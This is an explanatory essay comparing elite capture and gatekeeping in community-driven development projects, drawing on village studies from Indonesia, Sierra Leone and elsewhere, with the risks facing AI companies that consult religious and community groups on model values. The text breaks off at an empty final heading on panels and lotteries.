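# Elite capture and gatekeeping when communities are consulted on AI values

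## What community consultation on AI values is, and how it can be captured

Community consultation on AI values means asking a defined group of people how an AI model should behave, while the company that builds the model keeps the final decision. The group might be the adults of one country, the members of a faith or the residents of a town. People ask chatbots about grief, family, medicine, sexuality and belief. They disagree about the right answers, but a company still has to choose how its model responds.

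A company that asks a group for its views may hear mainly from the group's most powerful members. Elite capture occurs when people with more wealth, status or connections turn a process meant for a whole group to their own advantage. Much of the evidence comes from community-driven development, a kind of aid project in which villages choose and manage their own public works.

### How a developer gives a model its values

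Value setting means deciding which principles and default behaviours a developer will train a model to follow. It usually starts with a written document, which some companies call a constitution and others a model specification.

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new constitution. It replaced a list of standalone principles with a long explanation of why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations in which the constitution might matter, write replies that fit it, and rank possible replies. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material, so the wording of a principle may affect many training examples.

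OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document with hard rules, which no user or business customer can override, and defaults, which the model follows until someone asks for something else. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and asking the user to justify the business ethically first counts as a violation. A public health group or a temple committee might well have decided this the other way. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would not remove the need for such decisions, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs between values to make.

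A developer can put these decisions to outsiders in several ways. Online panels reach large numbers of people: Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, describes forums in which Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled thousands of participants from around the world on matters such as romantic relationships with chatbots. In a focus group, a moderator leads a handful of people through a discussion and a researcher writes up what they said. Companies also meet religious and community figures directly, and Anthropic has consulted theologians and ethicists about Claude's behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*

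### A village chooses between a road and a well

Suppose an aid agency offers a village enough money for either a road or a well and asks the residents to choose at a meeting. The headman owns two trucks and wants the road. The families in the outlying hamlets, who carry their water by hand, want the well. The headman can steer the result at five separate points without forbidding anything. *Elite Capture and Corruption in two Villages in Bengkulu Province, Sumatra* (Lucas, 2016) describes real examples of most of them in two Indonesian villages, Ladang Palembang and Bandar Agung.

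A local leader who wants a road can influence a consultation through its invitations. If only the hamlets near his house hear about the meeting, the outcome is probably decided before anyone speaks. In Ladang Palembang, residents of three poor upland hamlets said that nobody had invited them to the meetings about a piped water supply. But the project's facilitator remembered a meeting in an upland hamlet that drew too few people for a quorum, and took this to mean that the uplanders did not care. The pipes went to the lowland hamlets, partly for this reason and partly because of where the spring lay. Attendance at village meetings can be very low in any case. When some Indonesian villages held a vote on their projects instead, about 80 percent of villagers took part, which MIT News put at twenty times the usual turnout for a meeting. Invitations also determine who is heard in an AI consultation,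 since a company that asks a national religious council to send ten people will hear only from those the council thought to call.

Whoever writes the list of options can also steer the consultation. The headman can offer a choice between an eastern and a western route for the road and never mention the well. An outside agency can do this too, even without meaning to. *Localizing Development*, a World Bank report (Mansuri and Rao, 2013), cites research which found that villagers' stated needs often follow what they think the project can deliver, and that an agency can use a participatory exercise to legitimise priorities it has already set. An AI developer might ask how a chatbot should talk to couples about divorce without asking whether it should counsel couples at all.

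The form of the question also matters, because asking every faith for its five main principles gives an advantage to faiths that express their morality as principles. The anthropologist Webb Keane, interviewed in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), warns against treating religion as a store of moral principles that a company can extract, since this risks favouring some traditions and distorting others.

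A headman can influence a meeting by talking first and longest, or just by sitting where everyone can see him. *Tyranny/Transformation* (Christens and Speer, 2006), a review of critical writing on participation, reports case studies in which public discussion made people less candid. Where power is very unequal, speaking up is risky. In Bandar Agung, the headman had allegedly threatened to burn down the field huts of cultivators who did not vote for him, and Lucas found no one prepared to oppose him openly. An AI consultation that seats a senior cleric among members of his own congregation would have a milder form of the same problem.

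The headman's fourth opportunity is the written record. The agency that pays and the people who missed the meeting know only what is in the minutes. Bandar Agung's headman forged signatures on the village work groups' quarterly reports. When Lucas showed one report to a group's leader, the leader said all sixteen signatures were fake. An AI consultation can be distorted without forgery, because someone has to condense the votes, comments and transcripts into a few sentences that suit a constitution. Whoever writes those sentences can turn a hesitant majority into a firm rule or leave out a minority altogether. OpenAI describes much of the work on its Model Spec as translation, in which staff make existing material simpler and more consistent. This work is useful, but it gives the staff a good deal of discretion.

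Even if the well wins, someone still has to buy the cement and hire the diggers. In 2007 the Bandar Agung headman met with the leaders of ten work groups that had received government money for a bathing block and irrigation channels. He told them he would manage nine of the projects himself for a 20 percent "fee" and hand the tenth group's budget back to officials as a kickback. In 2010 a 20 percent budget cut shortened a planned road from 700 metres to 500 and still left a shortfall, which he wanted the work groups to cover with "voluntary contributions".

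Training and testing are the equivalent stage for a model. The developer's staff choose how much training material will reflect a community's principle, which tests will check for it and what happens when it clashes with another principle. Even if everyone is honest, the result may be poor, since OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind its document or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Villagers could measure the road, but people outside an AI company who get a disappointing reply from a chatbot will find it hard to tell whether the company trained for their principle and failed, or never tried.

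### Capture, control and gatekeepers

Powerful people may dominate a process without capturing it. Elite control is the broader condition in which leaders dominate, whether or not they gain from it or others lose. In Ladang Palembang, for example, one of the headman's brothers-in-law built a piped water scheme and refused to pay the headman a 5 percent kickback. Another maintained the pipes for a small monthly wage. The scheme connected 92 of the 114 lowland households. Its treasurer, who also came from the local elite, told Lucas that anyone three months behind on the fees would lose their water, whatever their position. The village secretary was two months behind at the time. One prominent family ran nearly everything, and the lowland villagers got clean water at a price they considered fair. The upland hamlets got none, so whether the scheme is a good example depends on whether they are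 counted as part of the community.

*Can the Design of Community-Driven Development Reduce the Risk of Elite Capture?* (Fritzen 2006) reports a similar pattern from earlier case studies by Aniruddha Dasgupta and Victoria Beard in seven Indonesian localities. Poor people still benefited where elites controlled the project, and they received less where power was most evenly spread. Dasgupta and Beard had picked places with a strong record of collective action, so the result may not apply to places without one. Some writers call such cases "benevolent capture", but "elite control" is clearer because it leaves open who gained.

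Capture can be hard to recognise from inside the group. *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau, 2004) describes a village association in the West African Sahel whose founder was a schoolteacher and a chief's son. A European aid organisation spent two years strengthening the association before it released any investment money. The founder then diverted funds by falsifying accounts and inflating invoices. When the aid organisation demanded that the members punish him, they re-elected him, and the accountant who had helped to expose him lost his job. The members reasoned that everyone around the founder had gained something and that a leader could fairly take more. They had few other ways to get foreign money, so a small share seemed better than nothing.

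A gatekeeper is a person or organisation that decides who is reached, who is heard or what is passed on. In Ladang Palembang, the facilitator who dismissed the upland hamlets helped to keep them out of the water project. WARSI, a local conservation organisation, was also a gatekeeper. It brought women's groups into the drafting of village rules on forests and water, and supported upland women who drove off fish poachers. It also helped to revive a council of customary law meant to connect the upland and lowland communities, though Lucas found no record of the council meeting after WARSI's project ended. Outside agencies often find it quickest to work through a few prominent people. Platteau quotes an older warning that this leaves an agency with "little or no communication with the community except through these leaders".

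Developer control is the power of the company developing an AI to choose whom to consult, what to ask and which answers to adopt. OpenAI, for instance, collects public feedback on its Model Spec and lets any employee propose changes, but final updates need approval from a range of its own departments. Developer control and elite capture need separate checks, because a company may faithfully follow every answer after hearing only from a community's bosses, or may recruit a fair cross-section of people and then ignore what they say.

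### Consultation and shared decision-making

In a consultation, people give their views and someone else decides. Shared decision-making gives the group a power that the organiser cannot simply set aside, such as a binding vote, a veto or control of a budget. The Indonesian Urban Poverty Project, which Fritzen studied, was designed to give communities this kind of power. Each community received an average of $40,000, and a local board chose the projects and managed the money outside the ordinary local government. Communities can still lose such formal power. Fritzen surveyed 250 localities and found that local officials had appointed just over a quarter of the board members themselves, against the project's guidelines.

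Anthropic's account of its constitution describes a more modest process of consultation. The company sought feedback from various outside experts and expects to do so again, but it does not commit to adopting their recommendations. Such consultation can still be useful because outsiders may notice problems that the company's staff have missed.

Young argues for going further. She traces participatory work on AI to several traditions, including participatory action research, which tries to move decisions to the people a project affects most. Other approaches gather opinions from users or a cross-section of the public, and Young worries that those with little at stake will drown out those with a lot. She concedes that the main difficulty with her preferred approach is that it tends to produce small systems built around one community's needs, while a commercial model serves many communities.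 Giving each community a binding vote would soon produce contradictory instructions, at least for behaviour the model cannot vary from user to user.

### Where participatory development came from

Aid agencies debated these problems long before AI companies did. Mansuri and Rao trace a first wave of participatory projects to the 1950s, when American aid officials and the Ford Foundation promoted village development partly as a democratic alternative to communism. By 1960 the approach had spread to more than 60 countries. Donors had largely abandoned it by the end of the 1960s, as fear of famine in Asia shifted money to technical programmes and many observers judged the village projects a failure. According to one historical account that Mansuri and Rao cite, donors were at fault for not acting on what they had learned about elite capture.

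Interest in participatory development revived in the 1980s, when critics such as Robert Chambers attacked large, centrally planned projects for ignoring what poor people knew and wanted. World Bank lending for community-driven development then rose from $325 million in 1996 to an estimated $2 billion in 2003, according to figures that Platteau cites. In 2013 Mansuri and Rao reported that the Bank had allocated almost $85 billion over a decade to participatory development more broadly, a total that includes support for local governments.

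The best-known attack on the revival was Cooke and Kothari's *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), a collection of essays by social scientists and development specialists. According to Christens and Speer, the editors identified three "tyrannies". The first is that funders use the language of participation while keeping control of decisions, much as a developer may in an AI consultation. The second is that group discussion hides differences in local power and sometimes deepens them. The third is that enthusiasm for participation crowds out other methods, including ones that rely on expertise or leadership. The contributors also argued that local people's involvement often just lends credibility to decisions that outsiders have already made.

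The book had critics too. In *Participation*, a hostile review in Alliance magazine, Barry Knight thought there was a case to make about the tyranny of participation, but that the contributors had failed to make it because they relied on secondary sources and offered little data. His complaint was fair for its time. When Mansuri and Rao took up the question twelve years later, they had almost 500 studies to draw on.

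## How much capture development programmes have found

Studies of villages from Sierra Leone to the Philippines have found anywhere from almost no elite capture to a good deal of it. Results vary partly because villages differ in how unequal they are and in whether anyone can challenge the leader, and partly because each measure misses certain kinds of capture.

### Three ways to measure capture

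The most direct way to measure capture is to compare the people who receive a benefit with the people who qualify for it. In a programme for poor households, a researcher records each household's consumption and any family ties to village leaders, then checks whether leaders' relatives receive the benefit more often than other families at the same level of consumption. Leaders' families are usually somewhat richer, so without holding consumption equal, a raw count could show them receiving less than average even when they receive more than they should.

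Checking who received a benefit works well for rice, cash or an insurance card, which go to a particular household, but less well for a road that anyone can use. It also misses favouritism among people who all qualify. Mookherjee's *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes* describes this as political clientelism, in which officials give benefits to poor families who vote for them and withhold them from equally poor families who do not. This is hard to detect from a list of recipients, especially when the budget is too small to cover everyone. Elites can also gain by keeping people away from a benefit. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, large landowners kept wages low by suppressing poor villagers' use of a government job guarantee. Checking the list of beneficiaries for landowners' names would not have revealed this.

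A second method is to ask residents what they want before a programme begins and then check whose wishes the chosen project matches. Of the three methods, this is the closest to what an AI developer would need, since a consultation on values distributes no money. Casey (2018) describes such a study in the Philippines in *Radical Decentralization*, a review of trials of community-driven development. The chosen projects matched the wishes of wealthier and better-educated households no more closely than anyone else's. But those households had wanted much the same things as their neighbours, so the study could hardly have detected capture if it had occurred.

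Matching preferences by type of project can also hide disputes about details such as location. Two families may both want a well but disagree about whose house it should be near. In an Afghan trial that compared secret ballots with consultative meetings, the ballots weakened elite men's influence over the type of project and also moved projects further from the headman's house. A study that recorded only the type would have missed the second effect. And if villagers ask for whatever they think the agency can deliver, a good match may reflect what the agency offers more than what the villagers want.

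The third method compares what a programme paid out with what researchers can account for. Casey cites estimates that 13 percent of funds went unaccounted for in a Sierra Leonean programme and 27 percent in an Indonesian one, and warns that there is little direct evidence on diversion. Researchers cannot tell from a gap in the accounts who took the money, or whether anyone did. Complete accounts would not prove that a project served everyone either, since the upland hamlets would still have had no pipes even if the water scheme in Ladang Palembang had accounted for every rupiah.

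Researchers in Sierra Leone devised a test that avoids some of these problems. They gave every village in their study a tarpaulin, which could be used to dry the whole village's grain or patch one person's roof, and set no conditions on its use. When they returned unannounced several weeks later, 90 percent of the villages were using the tarpaulin, and 86 percent of those had used it for a public purpose. About 57 percent of households said they had benefited directly. Leaders who could have taken the tarpaulin for themselves mostly had not. But a tarpaulin is cheap and its private use is easy to see, so the result may not apply to a construction budget.

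### Why inequality and uninformed voters encourage capture

*Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (Bardhan and Mookherjee, 2000) models an election with two parties and a lobby to explain why elites capture some governments more than others.

The voters in a district are poor, middle-income or rich. Some people in each class are informed, meaning that they know what the parties propose and vote partly on how it would affect them. Richer people are more likely to be informed. Uninformed voters respond to campaign spending instead. Only the rich have an organised lobby, which gives money to the parties on condition that their policies suit it.

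Each party therefore wants policies that informed voters like and money with which to win over the rest. Bardhan and Mookherjee show that a party in this position acts as if it were maximising the welfare of the whole district while counting some people more than others:

Weight of a poor or middle-income voter = share of that class who are informed

Weight of a rich voter = share of the rich who are informed + (L × M × P)

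L is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, and P is the party's chance of winning. M, the influence of campaign money, equals a constant times the share of all voters who are uninformed. If everyone is informed, M is zero, every voter has a weight of one, and both parties choose the policy that is best for the average citizen.

In an invented example, half the district is poor, 40 percent is middle-income and 10 percent is rich, and 20, 50 and 80 percent of these classes are informed, so 62 percent of voters are uninformed. If the constant is 2, half the rich pay into the lobby and the parties are evenly matched, a rich person has a weight of 1.11 and a poor person 0.2, a ratio of more than five to one. If the informed share of the poor rises to 60 percent, a poor person's weight triples to 0.6. A rich person's weight falls to 1.01, because there are fewer uninformed voters for campaign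 money to sway. The ratio drops to about 1.7 to one.

Poverty and inequality both worsen capture because they leave a district with more uninformed voters, so the lobby's money buys more influence. A safe seat also worsens capture, because the lobby has good reason to pay a party that will almost certainly win.

Many of the villages in this literature have no parties or campaign spending, and some have a hereditary headman, so the formula does not apply to them directly. Its two main factors probably do, since a village elite also benefits when other people do not know what is on offer and when its own members can organise more easily than everyone else.

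### Whether local or central control is worse

Bardhan and Mookherjee trace the presumption that smaller governments are easier to capture to the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that argued for the American constitution in 1787. To test it, they start from a case in which local and national elections would produce the same policies, then change one assumption at a time.

Two factors support the presumption that local governments are easier to capture than national ones. Voters may know more about national politics because it gets more press coverage, and the rich of a whole country are harder to organise than the rich of one town. Other factors make national capture more likely. Local races can be less predictable, which gives a lobby less reason to fund a favourite who may lose. A national party can also move its campaign money to the districts where voters know least, so a donation buys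 more influence than it would in a local race. But if half the districts are safe for one party and half for the other, every local race is lopsided while the national race is close, and capture is then worse at the local level.

The model predicts that transferring power to local governments will usually increase capture in the most unequal districts and reduce it in more equal ones. A national average could therefore show no change even if the poor lost ground in the most unequal districts.

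Local control has advantages that may outweigh some capture. *Political Decentralization*, an earlier review by Mookherjee (2015), describes the main one. Residents know how well a public service works but often cannot prove it to a distant ministry. If they elect the official in charge, they can vote him out without proving anything. They can also compare their own government with a neighbouring one.

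Central officials also misdirect aid, sometimes deliberately. According to Casey, a Bangladeshi programme that gave families food for keeping children in school reached the poor almost entirely because of choices made within villages. The central government's division of the food between villages did not favour poor ones. In three South Indian states, one in three drought-stricken areas received no relief between 2008 and 2019, while a third of the drought declarations went to areas that had no drought. Mookherjee's later review cites research attributing part of this misallocation to the ruling party's electoral interests.

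### What the large reviews found

In *Community-Based and Driven Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2004) reviewed the evidence when World Bank lending for such projects was growing fast. They found that elites dominated most of the projects, and that projects in more unequal communities tended to be of lower quality and to reach the poor less effectively. Even in close-knit communities, better-connected or more educated people could benefit more.

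The evidence behind these findings was weak, as Mansuri and Rao acknowledged. The working-paper version, *Community-based (and driven) development*, reports that no study had shown that the participatory part of a project caused any particular outcome. It also notes that several studies had found a U-shaped relationship between inequality and results, with the worst outcomes at middling levels of inequality. One possible reason is that a very dominant family has enough at stake to get a canal dug, whereas several moderately powerful families may fight over it.

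Mansuri and Rao's 2013 report distinguishes organic participation, which civic groups organise themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor sets up, and focuses on the induced kind. They argue that induced participation works best as a "sandwich", in which an effective central state supports it from above and civic groups push from below. Without the state's support, community control leaves residents to deal with their leaders alone.

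By the time Casey wrote, researchers had run randomised trials, in which communities were chosen by lot to receive a programme. She covered seven programmes and pooled the results of trials in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Sierra Leone, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The programmes improved local public goods such as wells and latrines by 0.12 standard deviations and economic welfare by 0.055. Both gains were modest but statistically clear. The effects were largest in Sierra Leone and almost zero in Congo.

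Some of the Sierra Leonean programme's gains lasted. Nearly twelve years after it began, its villages were almost twice as likely as the comparison villages to have a working floor for drying crops, and almost three times as likely to have a grain store. If leaders had taken most of the money, the villages would have had far fewer of these facilities.

The programmes did little to change who makes decisions in a village. In Sierra Leone, researchers offered each community a choice between salt and batteries and watched people decide. In the comparison villages, men spoke about twice as often as women, and only two of the twenty or so women who came said anything. Women in villages that had been through the programme were no more likely to speak. A community can therefore get a decent well from a process in which most women stay silent, and a researcher who measured only wells would judge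 that process a success.

Casey's conclusions come only from trials of prominent programmes, mostly in very poor countries during or shortly after a war. No trial had compared villages that managed their own projects with villages where the local government did the work. Casey also points out that participation takes poor people's time. A rule that the poorest must attend every meeting can place the heaviest burden on them.

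### What capture cost in Indonesia

Even where leaders take more than their share, the harm may be small. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, measured this harm in 400 Indonesian villages during the 2011 expansion of PKH, a cash programme for very poor families. PKH paid families between $67 and $250 a year if they met certain health and schooling requirements.

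Before the government announced the expansion, the team surveyed nine eligible households and the head of one hamlet in each village. They asked respondents to name the hamlet's leaders and the leaders' relatives, and counted a household as elite if at least two named it. They also separated formal leaders, who held government posts, from informal ones such as teachers and religious figures.

The team then randomly assigned each village a method for choosing recipients. In half the villages, officials used a proxy-means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things like its possessions and size. In the other half, people at a meeting ranked the households by poverty. Some of these meetings were open to everyone, and the hamlet head invited only five to eight leaders to the rest. About 59 percent of households attended the open meetings and 15 percent attended the invitation-only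 ones.

Leaders' families gained no advantage under any of these methods, even when only leaders were invited. The results were different for three older programmes. Compared with other families at the same level of consumption, formal leaders' families were about 5 percentage points more likely to have received an earlier cash payment, 8 points more likely to have free health insurance and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Informal leaders' families were 6 or 7 points less likely to receive each of these benefits. A study that combined the two kinds of leader could have missed both differences.

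Alatas and colleagues suggest that PKH was harder to capture because it reached so few people, about 12 percent of households in their data. A headman's cousin might pass for someone of middling means, but would struggle to pass for one of the poorest people in the village. An earlier version of the paper, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), reports that formal leaders gained their advantage when benefits were handed out, not when the lists were drawn up, so checking only the lists would have missed it.

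A rough calculation shows why the estimated loss from capture was so small. Formal leaders and their relatives made up about 15 percent of the population and were only 9 percent richer than everyone else. Capture was worst in health insurance, which 42 percent of households received and which leaders and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely to receive. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.08/0.42 and then by 0.09 gives about 0.003, so the average recipient was roughly 0.3 percent richer than without capture.

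In a fuller estimate, Alatas and colleagues counted extra money as worth much more to a poor household than to a rich one. They compared each programme with an ideal version that sent every payment to the poorest households. Health insurance achieved 61.8 percent of the possible gain, and would have achieved 62.9 percent without the leaders' advantage. Averaged over all four programmes, removing that advantage would add about half a percentage point. Running the poverty test properly on every household would add 7 to 17 points, depending on the programme. Most of that improvement would come from better data rather than adding households that village officials had left off the interview list.

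The result depends heavily on leaders being barely richer than their neighbours. If their families had been three times as rich, the same rough calculation would give almost 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The calculation also covers only who received a benefit, not who decided what the benefit would be. Still, the finding is convincing for programmes like these, and it counts against spending most of a budget on keeping headmen out and very little on collecting good data.

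Villagers also have limited knowledge of one another. Casey describes an earlier Indonesian experiment in which communities ranked their neighbours by poverty. Judged by household consumption, the rankings were slightly less accurate than a proxy-means test, but residents were much happier with the results. Accuracy fell as the meetings went on, presumably because people got tired. Elite capture did not detectably contribute to the errors.

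### What respect for a chief can tell an outsider

Indonesia may be one of the milder cases. Mookherjee's later review lists it with the Indian state of West Bengal among places where capture seems limited, and contrasts the evidence from both with studies of tribal chiefs in Malawi, religious leaders in Pakistan and well-connected borrowers in Thailand. The study of Sierra Leone's chiefs is especially relevant to consultation because it also examined what people said about their leaders.

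In 1896 British officials made paramount chiefs the only local government in the interior of Sierra Leone. A council of local notables elects each chief for life, and only members of recognised "ruling families" may stand. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013), in *Chiefs*, used the number of these families as a measure of competition. Where there are more families, a candidate has to satisfy more people to win, and a chief's family has more reason to fear losing the next election. The researchers counted the families by interviewing elders and oral historians in all 149 chiefdoms.

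Chiefdoms with more ruling families were better off. Being in the top quarter of chiefdoms, which averaged 7.7 families, rather than the bottom quarter, which averaged 1.8, was associated with literacy about 7 percentage points higher, from a base of 37 percent. Moderate or severe anaemia among young children was 13 points lower. Control of land may partly explain this, because farmers in chiefdoms with few ruling families more often needed the chief's permission to use a plot.

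The number of ruling families was not assigned at random, so something else could explain the difference. Acemoglu and colleagues checked colonial tax records from the 1890s and found no sign that chiefdoms with more ruling families had started out richer. The histories they collected suggest that the number often depended on accidents, such as whether a chief had a male heir. Controlling for distance to the coast, the railway and the main towns reduced the effect on schooling by only about one percentage point. The evidence that the number of families caused the difference is reasonably strong, though weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

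Surprisingly, in the survey of attitudes, people in chiefdoms with fewer ruling families were more likely to choose the statement "we should have more respect for authority" over one saying that citizens should question their leaders more. They were also more likely to say that only older people are mature enough to lead. They did more unpaid work for the village and went to more community meetings. By the paper's estimates, meeting attendance was about 12 percentage points higher in the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest ruling families than in the quarter with the most.

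Acemoglu and colleagues think that powerful chiefs had taken over civic life and used it to keep an eye on people, though an outsider who saw full meetings and respectful residents would probably conclude that the chief was doing well. Residents who need a chief's favour to get land have good reason to cultivate him, and they then have a stake in his staying powerful. One chief, asked whether he could influence how people voted in national elections, replied, "if I say left they go left". The anthropologist William Murphy, whom they cite, described community meetings in Sierra Leone as a way for elites to create an appearance of consensus around decisions they had made in private.

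Organising *against* a strong chief could also produce busy meetings, but it would not explain why people expressed more respect for authority. The researchers also tested whether more ruling families simply meant that more people had a relative in power, and their main results held.

The study does not show that respect for a leader without rivals is worthless as evidence of legitimacy. Respondents answered a question about authority in general, not about whether their own chief deserved the job. Someone who says that people should show more respect may think that they currently show too little. Even the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest ruling families averaged nearly two, so a chief with no possible rival is at the extreme of the study's range.

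People who depend on a leader may praise him whether he serves them well or badly, so their praise is not good evidence for or against him. In Maharashtra, villagers expressed more trust in large landowners where landownership was more concentrated, and poorer people fared worse in those places. Members of the Sahelian association that Platteau describes re-elected a founder who they knew had falsified the accounts. In surveys across Africa that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 61 percent of respondents reported considerable trust in traditional leaders and 51 percent in local government officials, and many of them may have had good reasons. To find out whether a leader serves people well, an outsider would have to look at what he has delivered, or ask people who can answer without risking their land.

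Political competition does not always reduce the harm. Mookherjee's later review describes research in Pakistan which found that electing members of entrenched political families did more harm where elections were closely fought. The researchers attribute this to clientelism, because a politician in danger of losing has more reason to buy votes with favours. In Afghanistan, villages with both a new elected council and traditional leaders lost more food aid to embezzlement when nobody had said which was in charge. Competition seems to restrain leaders when people can see what they do and can replace them for doing it badly. Two rival bodies with overlapping powers may instead both take money from the village.

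### The case for local elites

Some scholars think the debate focuses on the wrong people. Shapland, van Paassen and Almekinders, in *Employing the Elite Capture Critique to Legitimize Top-Down Control of Development Resources*, argue that talk of elite capture gives donors an excuse to keep control. When a headman decides how to spend the money, people call it capture, but they call it good project management when an aid agency does the same. Shapland and colleagues sorted 100 highly cited articles on elite capture and found that most were about local elites in poorer countries, while few scrutinised donors and aid organisations. They found only two studies, the Bangladeshi and Indonesian ones, that compared local capture with the errors of top-down programmes. In both, local capture was the smaller problem.

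They also argue that the usual picture of a grasping village elite is inaccurate in some places. In much of rural West Africa, labour is scarcer than land, so a leading family cannot secure its position by buying up fields. A study of 177 Senegalese villages found Gini coefficients between 0.14 and 0.18, where zero means perfect equality. Custom also puts heavy pressure on anyone with a surplus to share it with relatives and friends.

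The complaint about donors is fair, and it also applies to a company that consults a community but keeps the final decision. The argument that local capture is a minor problem is weaker. Shapland and colleagues count Casey among the reviewers who conclude that capture is generally not a problem, but Casey reports clear signs of it in Afghanistan. Economic equality also offers little protection when the money comes from abroad. The founder of the association Platteau describes owed much of his power to his dealings with a foreign donor, and he would have had that power even in a village where everyone was equally poor. Shapland and colleagues also concede that villagers who accept a leader's share may have learned to see an unfair arrangement as normal.

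Leaders sometimes do a job better than other villagers would. *Community driven development in fragile contexts* (Hatlebakk, 2022) describes a study of 132 infrastructure projects in 99 villages in northern Pakistan. Projects were better maintained when residents had taken part in choosing them and setting the rules for their use, but worse maintained when residents had taken part in technical decisions such as design and scale. This is a good argument for leaving technical decisions to people who understand engineering, but those people need not come from the headman's family.

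Hatlebakk also explains why villagers might knowingly let a leader take a cut. If villages compete for aid, a well-connected leader may be the reason the money came, and his neighbours may regard his share as a fee. If donors try to bypass him by working through local organisations, he may soon control those organisations. Hatlebakk suggests setting each village's budget by a fixed rule and letting the residents decide how to spend it. The leader can then no longer claim to have won the money, and his neighbours have less reason to pay him for it.

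## Judging whether an AI consultation runs the same risk

Most AI consultations give a community no money to spend, so the best-measured kind of elite capture, taking money through padded invoices or fees, is largely absent. But leaders also want things other than money, and members of a large community may find it harder to notice who gets them.

### How an AI consultation differs from a village project

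A leader who takes part in an AI consultation can gain influence, since one principle may shape a model's replies to millions of people. The leader's organisation also gains recognition, because the invitation makes it look like the voice of its community, and access, because its staff learn whom to call at the company. In May 2026 the Canadian news site CP24 carried an Associated Press report on a New York roundtable where companies including Anthropic and OpenAI met groups such as the Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. The organisers expected to hold more, in cities including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. An organisation with rivals in its own faith has good reason to want a seat at these meetings. But a seat is less tempting than a construction budget to someone who wants to get rich, so the risk is lower in that respect.

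When leaders capture influence, the harm depends on how far their opinions differ from members', much as the harm in Indonesia depended on differences in wealth. Suppose that 30 percent of a faith's members and 70 percent of its clergy want chatbots to discourage divorce. If half the people a developer consults are clergy, it will record about 50 percent support, which is 20 points too high. If clergy and members agreed, the same mix of people would not distort the result. The risk therefore varies from question to question, even within one consultation.

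The risk is also higher because members can see less of what came of an AI consultation than villagers can of a road or a well. Someone reading a chatbot's reply about divorce cannot tell what a bishop told the company. Some of these meetings are private, so members may not know that anyone spoke for them, in which case they cannot object. Pho (2026), in *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons*, describes clergy gathering at the University of San Francisco for a secret discussion of AI. A company that publicises its meetings may still leave out the details. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups but did not list the traditions. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), governance frameworks for AI rarely include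 a concrete way to link what a community said to a change in the system.

Village leaders often carry out a decision as well as influence it, which gives them a second chance to benefit. A religious council consulted on an AI's values doesn't get that chance, because the developer's staff train the model. This lowers the risk of elite capture but strengthens the developer's control. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. It describes control returning to whoever built or commissioned a system once it is running, even when local people had a large part in its design.

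The risk rises with the number of people each speaker represents. A hamlet head may speak for a hundred households, while a national religious body may speak for millions of people. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and a partner in the New York initiative, argued that religious leaders deserve a voice partly because they have billions of followers. Consulting a leader with a large following is efficient, but it hides more disagreement, and ordinary members have little chance of questioning a national spokesperson face to face. Large communities tend to have several organisations, though, so a developer that consults more than one may learn where they differ.

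The last difference lowers the risk for some groups. An aid agency can hardly build a well without the headman's cooperation, but a developer can survey members of a faith online without asking their clergy. This works less well for people who rarely go online, speak a language the company does not use or distrust strangers. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of how disability communities might set licence terms for their data, illustrates the trade-off in working through organisations instead. Its researchers worked with three disability organisations, and they acknowledge that this gave them depth but limited the range of views they heard.

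### Why developers may still need gatekeepers

Some researchers expect elite capture in AI consultations too, because developers seldom know a community well enough to reach it without help. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) warns that a few dominant actors with vested interests can take over a participatory process, usually for commercial gain or legitimacy. In *Position*, which argues for a "right to AI", Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) similarly say that well-funded institutions can set the agenda when other participants have few resources.

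A child-welfare system in the United States shows how an intermediary can be treated as the community. In August 2016, Allegheny County began using a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline about a family. The county reported seeking community input at various meetings, six of them specifically about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the county's documents and concluded that "community" there meant service providers. The meetings covered whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. In its documents, the county did not treat the use of signs of poverty to raise a family's score as an ethical question, though a poor family might well have asked about that first.

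Stand-ins for affected people are common in AI design more widely. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory projects and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. One team relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying. Another had teachers play the part of children, and a project on a health-counselling bot hired actors to play patients. A technology company had its own employees represent their demographic groups. Delgado and colleagues cite the literature on participatory development in warning that intermediaries can amplify some voices and leave out others.

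People can hold this view without wanting to get rid of gatekeepers. Tech Policy Press' *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* argues that community mediation already exists and works, and that AI governance ignores it by treating communities only as recipients of policy. The article concedes that local leaders are not automatically representative or immune to capture, and says communities should have ways to hold them to account.

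There is good evidence that developers and public agencies use intermediaries, but much weaker evidence on whether the intermediaries gave different answers from the people they represented, or gained anything by doing so. Allegheny's service providers may have represented families' views on data sharing quite faithfully. The county's records show gatekeeping, which makes elite capture possible but doesn't prove that it happened.

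### How panels and lotteries may get around leaders

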